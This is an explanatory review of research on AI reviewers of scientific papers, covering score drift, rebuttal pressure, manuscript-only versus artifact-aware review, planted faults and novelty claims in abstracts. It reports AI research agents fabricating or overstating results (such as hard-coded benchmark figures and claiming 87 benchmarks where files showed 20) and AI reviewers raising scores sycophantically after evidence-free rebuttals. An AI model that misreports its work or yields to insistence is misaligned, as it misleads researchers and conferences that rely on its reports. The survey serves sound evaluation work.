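# Can AI reviewers be talked into a better verdict? Overclaiming, persuasion and rebuttal pressure in machine review of research

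## What does an AI reviewer judge, and when should it change its mind?

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that reads a research paper and returns criticism and usually a score. Conferences and automated research systems have begun to use AI reviewers, largely because papers now arrive faster than experts can read them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) estimate that reviewing the 2026 round required about 184,000 hours of expert time, at two hours per review.

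Researchers want good verdicts on their papers, and they can overclaim, which means stating a result as stronger, broader or newer than the evidence in the paper supports. They can also word their claims confidently and argue when a reviewer objects. Human reviewers have always had to cope with this. Testing whether an AI reviewer's verdict follows the evidence or the authors' account of it requires some knowledge of how review works and a standard for when a score should change.

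### How a large conference reviews a paper

Most experiments on AI reviewers draw on ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes ICLR as one of the few venues that publish reviews, authors' replies and decisions for rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

The cycle takes about three months. Authors upload an anonymous paper, which under ICLR's 2027 rules can have at most nine pages of main text and an appendix of any length that reviewers need not read. Three to five reviewers then each write a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and some questions for the authors. They also score soundness, presentation and contribution separately, rate their own confidence, and give an overall rating. In its 2026 guide, ICLR asks reviewers to answer four questions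 before making a recommendation, including whether the paper supports its claims. In one of the guide's two sample reviews, the reviewer recommends rejection and lists an over-claim among the paper's faults.

ICLR then makes the reviews public, and the authors respond to each review with a written reply, called a rebuttal. They may also revise the paper, and the 2027 rules give them a tenth page for new results. Each reviewer reads the reply and keeps or changes the rating. ICLR asks reviewers to stay open to raising or lowering it and to explain what did or did not change their recommendation. In the guide's other sample review, the reviewer offers to raise the score if the authors clear up certain theoretical and experimental points. Finally, the reviewers confer with an area chair, the senior researcher in charge of the paper, and the conference accepts or rejects it. For the 2026 round,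 ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances, a rate of 27.4%.

From 2024 to 2026, ICLR's overall rating ran up to 10, but reviewers could choose only six values. These were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2024 and 2025, and the even numbers from 0 to 10 in 2026. On the 2026 scale, 4 is just below the acceptance line and 6 is just above it, so a single step can move a middling paper's rating across that line. Averages move much less than single ratings. By Kargaran and colleagues' count, the mean rating rose from 4.78 to 5.15 over the whole 2025 rebuttal period, so a half-point shift in an experiment's mean rating is large. ICLR switched to a scale of 1 to 4 for 2027, but most experiments so far use the older scales that run to 10.

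Midway through the discussion in ICLR's 2026 round, someone released the identities of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and collusion followed, and ICLR reset every score to its value before the rebuttals. Because of the reset, the public record holds no final version of those reviews, as *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) points out. Anyone studying how ICLR's human scores respond to rebuttals therefore has to use the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

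### What an AI reviewer reads, and where it works

An AI reviewer usually gets the same form as a human one. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) told three models to act as ICLR reviewers and gave them the conference's step-by-step advice. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave twenty models the main text of each paper, without the authors' names, and the ICLR 2027 form. The models returned sub-scores, strengths, weaknesses, questions, a rating and a confidence score.

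In the largest deployment so far, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) ran an AI review system on all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26, a general AI conference. The system assessed each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), using a code interpreter to test the mathematics and web search to find earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

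Even with code and search, that system worked from the submitted PDF. In this kind of manuscript-only review, the reviewer can notice that a claim contradicts a table, but it cannot tell whether the table matches the experiments. In an artifact-aware review, the reviewer can also inspect the code, logs and raw results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that writes research papers by itself and includes an artifact-aware reviewer, which gave the papers 5.0 for verifiability. Two outside models that had only the finished papers and a web search gave them 4.3 (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) and 2.8 (Meta's Muse Wonder). The system's own reviewer was a different model and had read earlier drafts, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from its access to the records.

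Other venues have followed AAAI or gone further. Agents4Science, an experimental conference, used fully automated reviewer agents. UT Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* set out to compare the usefulness and accuracy of different AI tools' reviews at that language-technology conference. ICIS, an information systems conference, piloted an AI review service in 2026 for authors who asked for it. ECIS, in the same field, will review papers this way in 2027 unless their authors opt out, according to its *FAQ*. ICLR (2026) kept AI feedback out of the decision by giving it privately to authors, through a Google tool, in the week before the deadline and barring reviewers from seeing it. AI verdicts also influence research that has not yet reached a conference. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives AI agents open research problems and uses a model to grade the papers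 they write.

A good deal of AI reviewing happens without permission. The machine-learning conference ICML banned language models for some of its 2026 reviewers and allowed others limited help. In the anonymous survey behind *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using one anyway. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports 795 reviews that broke the ban. The conference rejected 497 papers because the reviewer their authors had nominated wrote one of these reviews. ICLR 2026 let reviewers use such tools if they disclosed it. A detector labelled 15,899 of its 75,800 reviews (21%) as AI-generated, a figure that Baumann, Pei and colleagues rely on in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help if reviewers disclose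 it and submit the assessment they wrote themselves.

In head-to-head experiments, King and Worthington (2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But comparing written reviews can't show whether a reviewer would drop an excellent criticism as soon as an author objected.

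### When a score should move

An AI reviewer should change its score in response to evidence, but not when only the wording changes or the authors merely insist. Evidence includes new data, arguments the reviewer had not considered, and corrections, such as a pointer to a table it overlooked. An evidence-free rebuttal confidently contradicts the criticism without offering any of these, so it does not warrant a change in score.

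The same standard applies to the paper itself. A researcher can make a content-preserving rewrite, with different wording and emphasis but the same methods and results, or can vary only the assertion strength, meaning how confident or cautious the claims sound. Either way the reviewer reads the same science twice. (Instructions hidden in the file for the model to obey are tampering and not persuasion.)

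Human scores are a poor standard for checking AI scores because reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Among ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. Nobody knows a paper's true score, but a change without substance doesn't alter it. We can therefore compare an AI reviewer's scores for the same paper before and after such a change without knowing the true score.

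Clearer writing is a harder case because it can justify raising some scores but not others. ICLR lists clarity among a paper's possible strengths and scores presentation separately. If a rewrite makes a muddled paper readable, the paper deserves a higher presentation score, and a little of that may properly carry over to the overall rating. Soundness and contribution scores should usually stay the same, because they depend on the research, which the rewrite did not change. The exception is when bad prose hid evidence. A reviewer that finds the control experiment only in the second version has learned something about the research, so it should drop its complaint about the missing control and may raise the soundness score. A higher soundness score is not justified if the list of weaknesses stays the same.

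### Telling evidence from insistence

The first obstacle to measuring any of this is noise, because a model often gives the same paper a different score when it reviews it again. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study that repeated each review ten times. The steadiest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave an identical score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers, although scores for more than nine papers in ten stayed within one point. The older GPT-4o mini, which rated papers from their abstracts in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), was much less consistent, and differences between the papers accounted for only about 42% of the variation in its single scores. One rise from 4 to 6 after a rebuttal may therefore be chance, so each version should be scored several times and the scores averaged.

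Averaging several runs does not correct scores that are too high or too low overall. In the GPT-4o mini experiment, using five runs instead of one did not reduce the model's bias against rejecting papers. Score levels also differ widely between reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), four of six AI reviewers rated 80 to 99% of a set of ICLR 2026 papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two did so for 7 to 17%. Guo found a similar difference within one product line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 placed 82% of a sample on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, placed 12% there. The comparison therefore has to stay within one version of one model, where a constant bias toward harshness or leniency largely cancels out.

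The measure needs three averages for the same paper: *S*₀ before any change, *S*₁ after an empty change, and *S*₂ after a change that adds evidence. The unwarranted shift is *S*₁ − *S*₀. The full shift is *S*₂ − *S*₀, and the part justified by the evidence is *S*₂ − *S*₁.

In an invented example, an AI reviewer scores a paper ten times on ICLR's 2026 scale and gives it a 4 each time, objecting that a control experiment is missing. The authors reply that the criticism is mistaken and the results are convincing as they stand, without adding any evidence. Three of the ten runs now give a 6, which raises the average from 4.0 to 4.6. In a separate trial, which starts again from the original reviews, the authors run the missing control and report that it supports their results. Five of the ten runs now give a 6, and the average is 5.0. The new experiment accounts for only 0.4 of that one-point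 increase, because a reply without evidence had already raised the average by 0.6 in the first trial.

Ten runs on one paper are far too few for such a conclusion, because the standard error of the 0.4 in the example is about 0.43. Over a hundred papers that behaved alike, it would shrink to about 0.04. With enough papers, repeated runs on each one matter less. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compared effects estimated from one review of each version with effects estimated from three, and they differed by 0.04 rating points on average.

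The subtraction assumes that insistence has the same effect in a reply with data as in one without. If a reviewer ignores the tone when there are results to look at, 0.4 understates the effect of the evidence. A cleaner trial would report the new control in neutral wording. Rescoring can also change a score without any rebuttal. Guo removed the scores from reviews that Opus 4.6 had written and had the same model rate the papers again, using the papers and its own critiques. The accept share fell from 82% to 64%. A careful experiment therefore includes a plain request to score again and takes *S*₀ from that.

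### Two opposite errors

An AI reviewer can raise its score after a reply that contains nothing new. One possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy, which authors have an incentive to exploit. Human reviewers also yield to pressure. Schaeffer (2025), in *Alternative Reviewing Rubric for Machine Learning Conferences*, quotes ICML's organisers on authors who have the time during rebuttal week to "wear down" reviewer objections.

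The opposite error is to refuse a valid correction and keep the same score after the authors have shown that a criticism was wrong or have filled a gap the reviewer pointed out. This matters because AI reviewers are sometimes wrong. Guo had another model check the weaknesses that two versions of Opus listed for 30 papers against the text of those papers. The text contradicted 8% of the weaknesses listed by the earlier version and 5% of those listed by the later one. The reviews listed a median of 12 and 27 weaknesses respectively, so that is roughly one false criticism per paper, which an author ought to be able to get withdrawn.

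A reviewer that never changed a score would be immune to the first error and helpless against the second. Nor can the difference between the two shifts tell the errors apart, as four invented reviewers show:

| Invented reviewer | Shift after an evidence-free rebuttal | Shift after the missing control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | +0.6 | +1.0 | 0.4 |
| Gives way to anything | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
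| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves only for evidence | 0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |

The second and third reviewers have the same difference and opposite faults, so a study has to report both shifts.

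## Do AI reviewers check a paper's claims or take them on trust?

Authors can get a better verdict without arguing, by making claims in the paper that the reviewer never checks. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript has to take the experiments on trust. Papers written by AI agents are useful for measuring the harm this trust does, because the agents leave behind code, logs and result files that anyone can compare with the paper.

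### 117 papers by AI agents

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, a test bed in which three coding agents each made three attempts at each of 13 computer-science topics. The agents were Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.6), Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (running Moonshot's K2.5). In each attempt, the agent chose the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, with only short guidelines to follow. This produced 117 papers, 39 per agent.

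The researchers first scored every paper on ICLR's ten-point scale with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reads only the manuscript. On this measure the best agent, Claude Code, looked about as good as human researchers. Its papers averaged 5.45, compared with 4.93 for Codex's and 4.24 for Kimi Code's. The tool gave an average of 5.59 to 100 human papers that ICLR accepted in 2025, and 5.34 to 100 that ICLR rejected.

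Two of the researchers then checked each paper against its files for reported results that did not match the output, and for settings or components that were missing from the code. They found such mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's, or about 44 of the 117. Fake or garbled references appeared in 8%, 36% and 72% of the papers, respectively. The researchers judged that none of the papers reached the acceptance bar of a top conference.

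Some of the mismatches were fabrications. For one paper on image recognition, Kimi Code wrote benchmark figures into its program and sampled numbers around them to produce its "results". Others were more familiar overclaims. In a study of compilers, Claude Code reported an evaluation on 87 benchmarks when its files supported only 20. The Stanford tool gave that paper 5.60, the same as the average for accepted human papers.

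### How well the scores separate good papers from bad

The comparison with human papers is weaker evidence for the agents than it looks, because the tool barely distinguished the papers that ICLR accepted from those it rejected. Its average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25 points, while the human reviewers' averages for the same papers differed by 1.52 points (6.54 and 5.02). Zhang and colleagues also labelled each of the tool's reviews as recommending acceptance or rejection, counting borderline accepts as accepts. By that count, the tool favoured 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

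The gap in human scores is partly circular, though, because ICLR uses those scores in deciding which papers to accept. A second panel of humans would probably have produced a narrower gap, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed. Other AI reviewers also separate accepted from rejected papers better than the Stanford tool does. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, the median rating from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was 6 for accepted ICLR papers and 4 for rejected ones, while the medians from Google's model were 8 and 6. Medians on such a coarse scale can exaggerate small differences, but for all three models the difference was far larger than chance would produce.

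Google's model was two points more generous than the others to both groups, and default leniency can vary even more within one company. *All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026) had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from PeerRead, an open collection of papers with their human reviews. The human acceptance rate was about 67%. o3 and GPT-5 accepted a similar share, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted more than 98%. Reviewers that lenient would also accept a modest version of the same paper, so authors hardly need to oversell.

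A model can have a realistic acceptance rate and still accept the wrong papers. If two reviewers each accepted 67% of papers at random, they would agree on 56% of them (0.67² + 0.33²). Measured against the human decisions, all six models did extremely poorly on accuracy, precision and recall. Verma and Landrum link the leniency to the models' values. On a standard psychological questionnaire, the models favoured concern for others and openness to change over tradition and self-interest. But all six models shared these values, so they can't explain why two of the models accepted about thirty percentage points fewer papers than the rest.

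### What changes when the reviewer can open the files

ResearchArena also included artifact-aware review, in which each of the three agents reviewed all 117 papers, including its own, with read-only access to the code, logs and results. The average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that manuscript-only review overrates papers like these. The mismatches they found by hand support this conclusion, but the drop in scores is much weaker evidence because access to the files was not the only change.

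The manuscript-only scores came from one outside tool and the artifact-aware scores from three different agents. Zhang and colleagues told those agents to reject any paper whose numbers did not match its result files. They also allowed only even scores and set the acceptance threshold at 8. The agents had to look up the references online, which a manuscript-only reviewer with web search could do too. Any of these differences could lower a score.

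The three agents also disagreed sharply with one another, as their average scores show:

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford tool, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Claude Code, with files | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex, with files | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code, with files | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Average of the three agents | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
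| *Papers with mismatches* | *31%* | *5%* | *77%* |

Kimi Code, which had access to the files, scored every group about three-quarters of a point higher than the Stanford tool, which did not. If Kimi Code had been the only artifact-aware reviewer, access would have appeared to raise scores. Over all 117 papers, the agents' average scores ranged from 2.89 (Codex) to 5.69 (Kimi Code), and that 2.80-point gap is more than three times the largest drop.

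Two of the three agents also seem to have made little use of what they could see. Claude Code scored all three groups about a point below the Stanford tool, and Kimi Code scored them all the same amount above it, although mismatches were about fifteen times as common in one group as in another. Only Codex treated the groups differently, marking its own papers down by one point and the others' by more than two. It may have checked the files more carefully than the other agents, or it may have preferred its own kind of paper.

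The three agents gave the compiler study with 67 missing benchmarks an average score of 5.33, well above the average for Claude Code's papers, even though they had been instructed to treat such a mismatch as grounds for rejection. But all three gave a score of 0, reserved for trivial, wrong or fabricated work, to a Kimi Code paper on privacy that the Stanford tool had rated 5.30. Access to the files can therefore overturn a verdict, but only if the reviewer reads them and acts on what it finds.

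In ResearchArena, the drop was larger for all three AI agents on topics that needed graphics processors than on topics that ran on ordinary ones, which is harder to explain by harsher reviewers. The drop was 0.92 on graphics-processor topics and 0.74 on the others for Claude Code, 0.66 and 0.02 for Codex, and 1.12 and 0.43 for Kimi Code. A uniformly harsher reviewer would have lowered both by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents write better-looking papers in well-established fields such as computer vision, where the experiments are also more likely to fail. The study also can't rule out that the reviewers had different tastes in topics.

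In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could spot faults in projects produced by two automated research systems, either from the paper alone or with the logs and code as well. The four faults were choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, picking a flattering metric, and reporting whichever run did best on the test data. For each fault they used 200 projects, half of which had it. With the paper alone, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. It caught 78% of the faults instead of 47%, and its false alarm rate fell from 44% to 30%.

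Some of that gain comes from how Luo and colleagues made the test. When a fault was rare in the real projects, as data leakage was, they planted it by editing the code and logs, so the paper may give no sign of it. Accuracy rose by 35 points for leakage and 25 for flattering metrics, the two faults they name as planted, but by only 15 to 17 for the other two. The prompt also told the model which fault to look for, which a reviewer doesn't normally know. Access probably helps an ordinary reviewer less than the headline figures suggest, but this is still much better evidence than the drop in ResearchArena. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, likewise argue that a reviewer of agent-written research should check each claim against the code, because the text alone doesn't reliably reveal hard-coded figures or unimplemented methods.

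### Credit for admitting failure

Zhang and colleagues noticed that both kinds of AI reviewer counted candour about negative results as a strength, which they think human reviewers would not do. They give no figures for this. The artifact-aware reviewers may have done so partly because they were instructed that negative results with honest analysis can be significant, but the Stanford tool did not use those instructions.

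Candour deserves some credit, since a reviewer that punished it would push authors towards overclaiming. But a manuscript-only reviewer can't tell whether an admission is complete, and admitting that a study is small doesn't remove that limitation. The title of one Codex paper described it as a pilot with 12 test items. The Stanford tool gave it 6.30, well above the average for accepted human papers, while the reviewing agents with access to the files gave it 4.67. The agents that wrote the papers also had a reason to display honesty, because their writing guidelines stated that reviewers reward it.

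The published scores allow a rough check on whether candid papers scored higher. Nine of the 117 titles use the word "negative" to describe the paper's own result. The Stanford tool gave the three by Claude Code an average of 5.97, half a point above that agent's usual score. The five by Codex averaged 4.94, no better than its other papers, and the one by Kimi Code scored 4.40, slightly above that agent's average. Nine papers are too few to show whether candour helped, and a better test would use pairs of papers that present the same failure in different ways.

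### Correct numbers, overstated claims

A reviewer can find most of ResearchArena's mismatches by comparing a paper with its files. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out five studies, choosing each research question and writing up the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took a copy of each first draft and its records, re-ran the analysis and wrote a review. The reported numbers reproduced in all five cases, but the reviewer still listed 40 findings across the drafts and asked for major revisions to four of them and minor revisions to the other.

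The main faults were in interpretation. One study asked whether a new kind of satellite data helped to map small wetlands. Its abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The reviewer rated only one finding critical, in another study on matching similar wetlands. As a planned control, the agent had shuffled the satellite data to remove any useful information, and the shuffled data changed the results as much as the real data did. A rule the agent wrote before seeing the results required it to qualify the gain, but the abstract reported the gain without the qualification. After the review, the agent rewrote its main result to say that a gain from the satellite data "was not established".

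Re-running the code can't expose faults like these, because the code was fine. The system required the agent to save its plans before running the experiments, so the reviewer could also compare each draft with those plans. If a paper prints all four estimates, a reviewer that sees only the manuscript can notice that the abstract quotes the best one. But it can't know about a planned comparison that the author dropped without saying so.

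The agent adopted 29 of the 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part. A model that tends to agree with its critics might adopt bad advice too. Earlier in each run, however, a different model had criticised the agent's five best candidate questions, and the agent turned down 30 of the 119 points, mostly because they concerned candidates it had already dropped or cited work it had not checked in full.

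The study was limited to five runs, all with a reviewer, so there was no comparison without one. The reviewer re-ran the agent's own code, which would have reproduced any error in it. The reviewer did not check the final versions, and the two outside models that scored them had no access to the code or records. Nobody had a complete list of faults, so it is unknown how many the reviewer missed.

### Planted faults

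Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested what AI reviewers miss by planting faults in copies of 133 published AI papers. They assumed that a paper's results should support its conclusions, and that its conclusions should support its advertised finding. A language model then broke one of these links in each copy. In some copies it overstated the finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or by dropping the conditions under which the finding held. In others it added an unmeasured improvement to a conclusion, or weakened a result and left the conclusion unchanged. Three human annotators checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed about individual cases.

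Other copies had harmless edits such as British spelling, small typing errors or a changed layout. Unlike a content-preserving rewrite, a fault changes the support for a claim, so the score ought to fall. Twelve AI reviewers read the copies, 391 with faults and 540 without. Dycke and Gurevych measured how many comments concerned soundness, what share of the statements were positive, and what score the paper got. No reviewer reacted significantly more to the faults than to the harmless edits on any of these measures.

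They also checked that their method could detect a reaction by simulating a reviewer that mentioned the planted fault and lowered its score. The method detected this reaction on all three measures. When they divided each reviewer's extra reaction to the faults by the spread that harmless edits caused, the simulated reviewer scored 1.70 and the best real one 0.13.

The models in that experiment, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are now old, and a fault that a reviewer mentions in passing may not move an average. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether reviews of 115 papers from the same dataset listed the planted fault as a weakness. The reviewer from the automated research system AI Scientist-v2, running on a large open-weight model, Qwen3.5, listed it for 21% of the papers. The ProReviewer system, which uses a much smaller model trained for the task, listed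 it for 27%.

The reviewers that ran on Qwen3.5 were least likely to mention overstated findings. AI Scientist-v2's reviewer mentioned only 9% of these, compared with 26% of the altered results and 27% of the altered conclusions. Two other reviewers on the same model mentioned 10%. These edits come closest to how authors overclaim in practice, by strengthening the headline claim without changing the experiments.

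Current models do much better on simple errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first version was useless because the models caught the errors at once. The benchmark became hard enough only after its makers also deleted text, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Different models tended to catch different errors, so several models together found more errors than one model alone.

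Success on a benchmark like this doesn't show that a reviewer would object to an overstated conclusion. Some benchmarks do include blunt overstatements. One planted error in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods", which a reviewer can refute from the reviewed paper's own results. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers only faults visible on the page, such as a mathematical mistake or a citation that doesn't support the sentence. It leaves out missing controls and interpretive judgment because these are harder to measure and generally have no agreed right answer. An abstract that leads with the largest of four accurate estimates would be hard to score in such a test, since every number is correct.

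### Retracted papers

Retracted papers are an imperfect test of whether AI reviewers check a paper's claims. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study by Thelwall and colleagues in which GPT-4o mini wrote 30 quality reports on each of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. This doesn't prove that the model reviewed the science badly, because a paper's original text doesn't include its retraction notice, and invented data can look sound on the page.

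Some of the problem is that models don't know which papers have been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. Without web access, the models wrongly said in 82 to 88% of cases that the article had not been retracted. They made the opposite mistake only 28 times in almost 49,000 answers about sound articles.

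Thelwall then tested whether the models could judge the science for themselves. He gave them the full text of ordinary published articles from eight journals and asked whether the methods contained any clear errors, telling them to leave out anything they were unsure of. Google's Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS did so in 58 to 95%, depending on the journal. Thelwall looked at 30 of the articles and found that some of the supposed errors were not errors and others were trivial. Only two complaints were plausible, and he could not be sure of those. If a reviewer finds faults in nearly every paper, those faults don't help identify the bad papers, so a long list of weaknesses is poor evidence that the reviewer has checked anything.

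The gap in the models' knowledge of retractions probably begins with their training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers appeared in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training language models. For 79% of a sample of 145 of these, the collection contained no mention of the retraction. The same study searched for 400 randomly chosen retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free bibliographic database, which held 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. An AI reviewer that looked up every paper in a submission's reference list there would catch nearly all retractions of that kind, without having to judge the science.

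## Does a confident or overstated abstract raise the score?

An AI reviewer that doesn't check a paper's claims is most likely to base its score on the abstract, which comes first, is short, and is where authors present their results most favorably. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, explains that most studies of AI scoring for published articles give the model only the title and abstract, because adding the full text does not improve the results.

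### How much the rest of the paper adds

Models can score papers moderately well from their titles and abstracts. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, GPT-4o mini rated 232 ICLR 2025 submissions this way, and its ranking correlated at 0.42 with the human reviewers' average scores. That sample had unusually many very good and very bad papers, which are easier to tell apart. Over all 11,513 scored submissions, the correlation fell to 0.20. A single human reviewer did better that year, with a correlation of 0.45 between their ranking and the average of the others.

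The same study compared abstracts with model-written summaries of the full paper, each 200 to 300 words long. The abstracts gave higher correlations under all five scoring methods, averaging 0.33 against 0.18 for the summaries. The full paper may still be useful, because a summary that short leaves out most of it.

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared scores based on the full text with scores based on only the title and abstract. The study used 58 articles by staff of the University of Sheffield's information school, which colleagues there had already privately rated for quality. Three models scored each article 30 times. Their average scores tracked the colleagues' ratings moderately well, and about equally well with or without the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing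 at quality and not evaluating it, since they did about as well without the methods and results. With only 58 articles, however, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the full text.

Other studies have found a small benefit from full text. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes*, found that it raised the correlation with human scores from 0.38 to 0.46 for ICLR papers, and from 0.00 to 0.09 for papers on the publishing platform F1000Research. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a model compared 100 papers in pairs, and its agreement with human reviewers was 0.04 to 0.10 higher when it had the full text. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026), which also had models compare papers, found a slight gain that was not statistically significant.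 Full text probably helps a little, at least for conference papers. It also tends to raise the scores, according to Thelwall, so the higher scores may not be much more accurate.

A model can reasonably give a paper a decent score from its abstract alone, because researchers who have achieved more usually have more to report. But the score then depends on authors describing their work honestly. In *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024), Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that ChatGPT is probably relying on what authors claim in their abstracts, and they warn that authors could learn to exaggerate to get better scores.

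A conference's AI reviewer normally gets the whole paper, so it could check the abstract against the rest, but it may not. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, gave a review system running on GPT-4o different amounts of one paper and asked it the same questions each time. When asked whether the work had a strong background and an important question, it answered essentially the same way from the title and abstract as from the full paper. This is weak evidence, though, because an abstract is the natural place to look for that answer, and the system looked up passages that seemed relevant instead of reading papers from start to finish.

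### Novelty claims in 99,245 articles

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, cite an analysis of eight journals in which science articles generally stated their claims more confidently in the abstract than in the discussion. They studied one kind of bold claim, that the work is new, across 99,245 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the national assessment in which expert panels grade research from one star to four for originality, significance and rigour.

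Kousha and Thelwall first compiled a list of phrases used to claim that a method, finding or study is new or the first of its kind. They collected the 30,303 three-word sequences that were common in the abstracts, and a small Google model, Gemma 3, picked out 810 that might express such a claim. Both researchers then judged the 810 independently and kept the 282 that both considered clear. Of the 98,820 abstracts with an overall score, 17,257 (17.5%) contained at least one of these phrases.

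Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini) each scored every article five times against the REF's criteria, reading only the title and abstract. Articles with a novelty phrase scored higher on average in all four of the REF's broad subject groups, by between 0.080 points (health and life sciences) and 0.106 points (social sciences) on the four-point scale. These differences are small, but they can change an article's rank. AI scores bunch so tightly that, as Langfeldt and colleagues point out, they are useful mainly for ranking articles.

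GPT-5 mini also scored originality, significance and rigour separately, and in the sciences most of the difference was in originality. In health and life sciences, articles with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. Engineering and the physical sciences showed the same pattern, with rigour very slightly lower. In the social sciences all three scores were higher, originality most of all (0.133). The differences were most even in the arts and humanities, at 0.074 for originality, 0.053 for significance and 0.037 for rigour. Originality had the largest difference in 30 of the 34 fields, and the four exceptions were arts and humanities fields with few such phrases. A sensible reader would respond much as the model did in the sciences, because a claim to be first is a reason to think that work is original but not that its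 methods are sound. So the science scores don't suggest that the phrases led the model to rate the articles higher on everything, though the arts and humanities scores might. None of these differences show whether the articles deserved their higher originality scores.

Kousha and Thelwall could not compare the AI scores with expert grades for the same articles, because the REF had deleted individual grades to protect privacy. As a proxy, they used the average grade of all the journal articles that a department had submitted in that field. They converted the AI scores and departmental averages into percentile ranks within each field, then subtracted the departmental rank from the AI rank to get each article's "rank gain". Articles with novelty phrases had larger gains in 33 of the 34 fields, significantly so in 26. In clinical medicine, the published figures imply that an article with such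 a phrase had a larger gain than one without it in about 54% of random pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

This result doesn't show that the models were more impressed by novelty claims than the experts were, because the proxy gives every article from a department the same grade. Suppose the experts gave four stars to two highly original articles from a department and three stars to its other eight. All ten would have a proxy of 3.2. If the abstracts of the two original articles accurately described them as new, and the models rewarded them for it, both would show a rank gain even though the models agreed with the experts.

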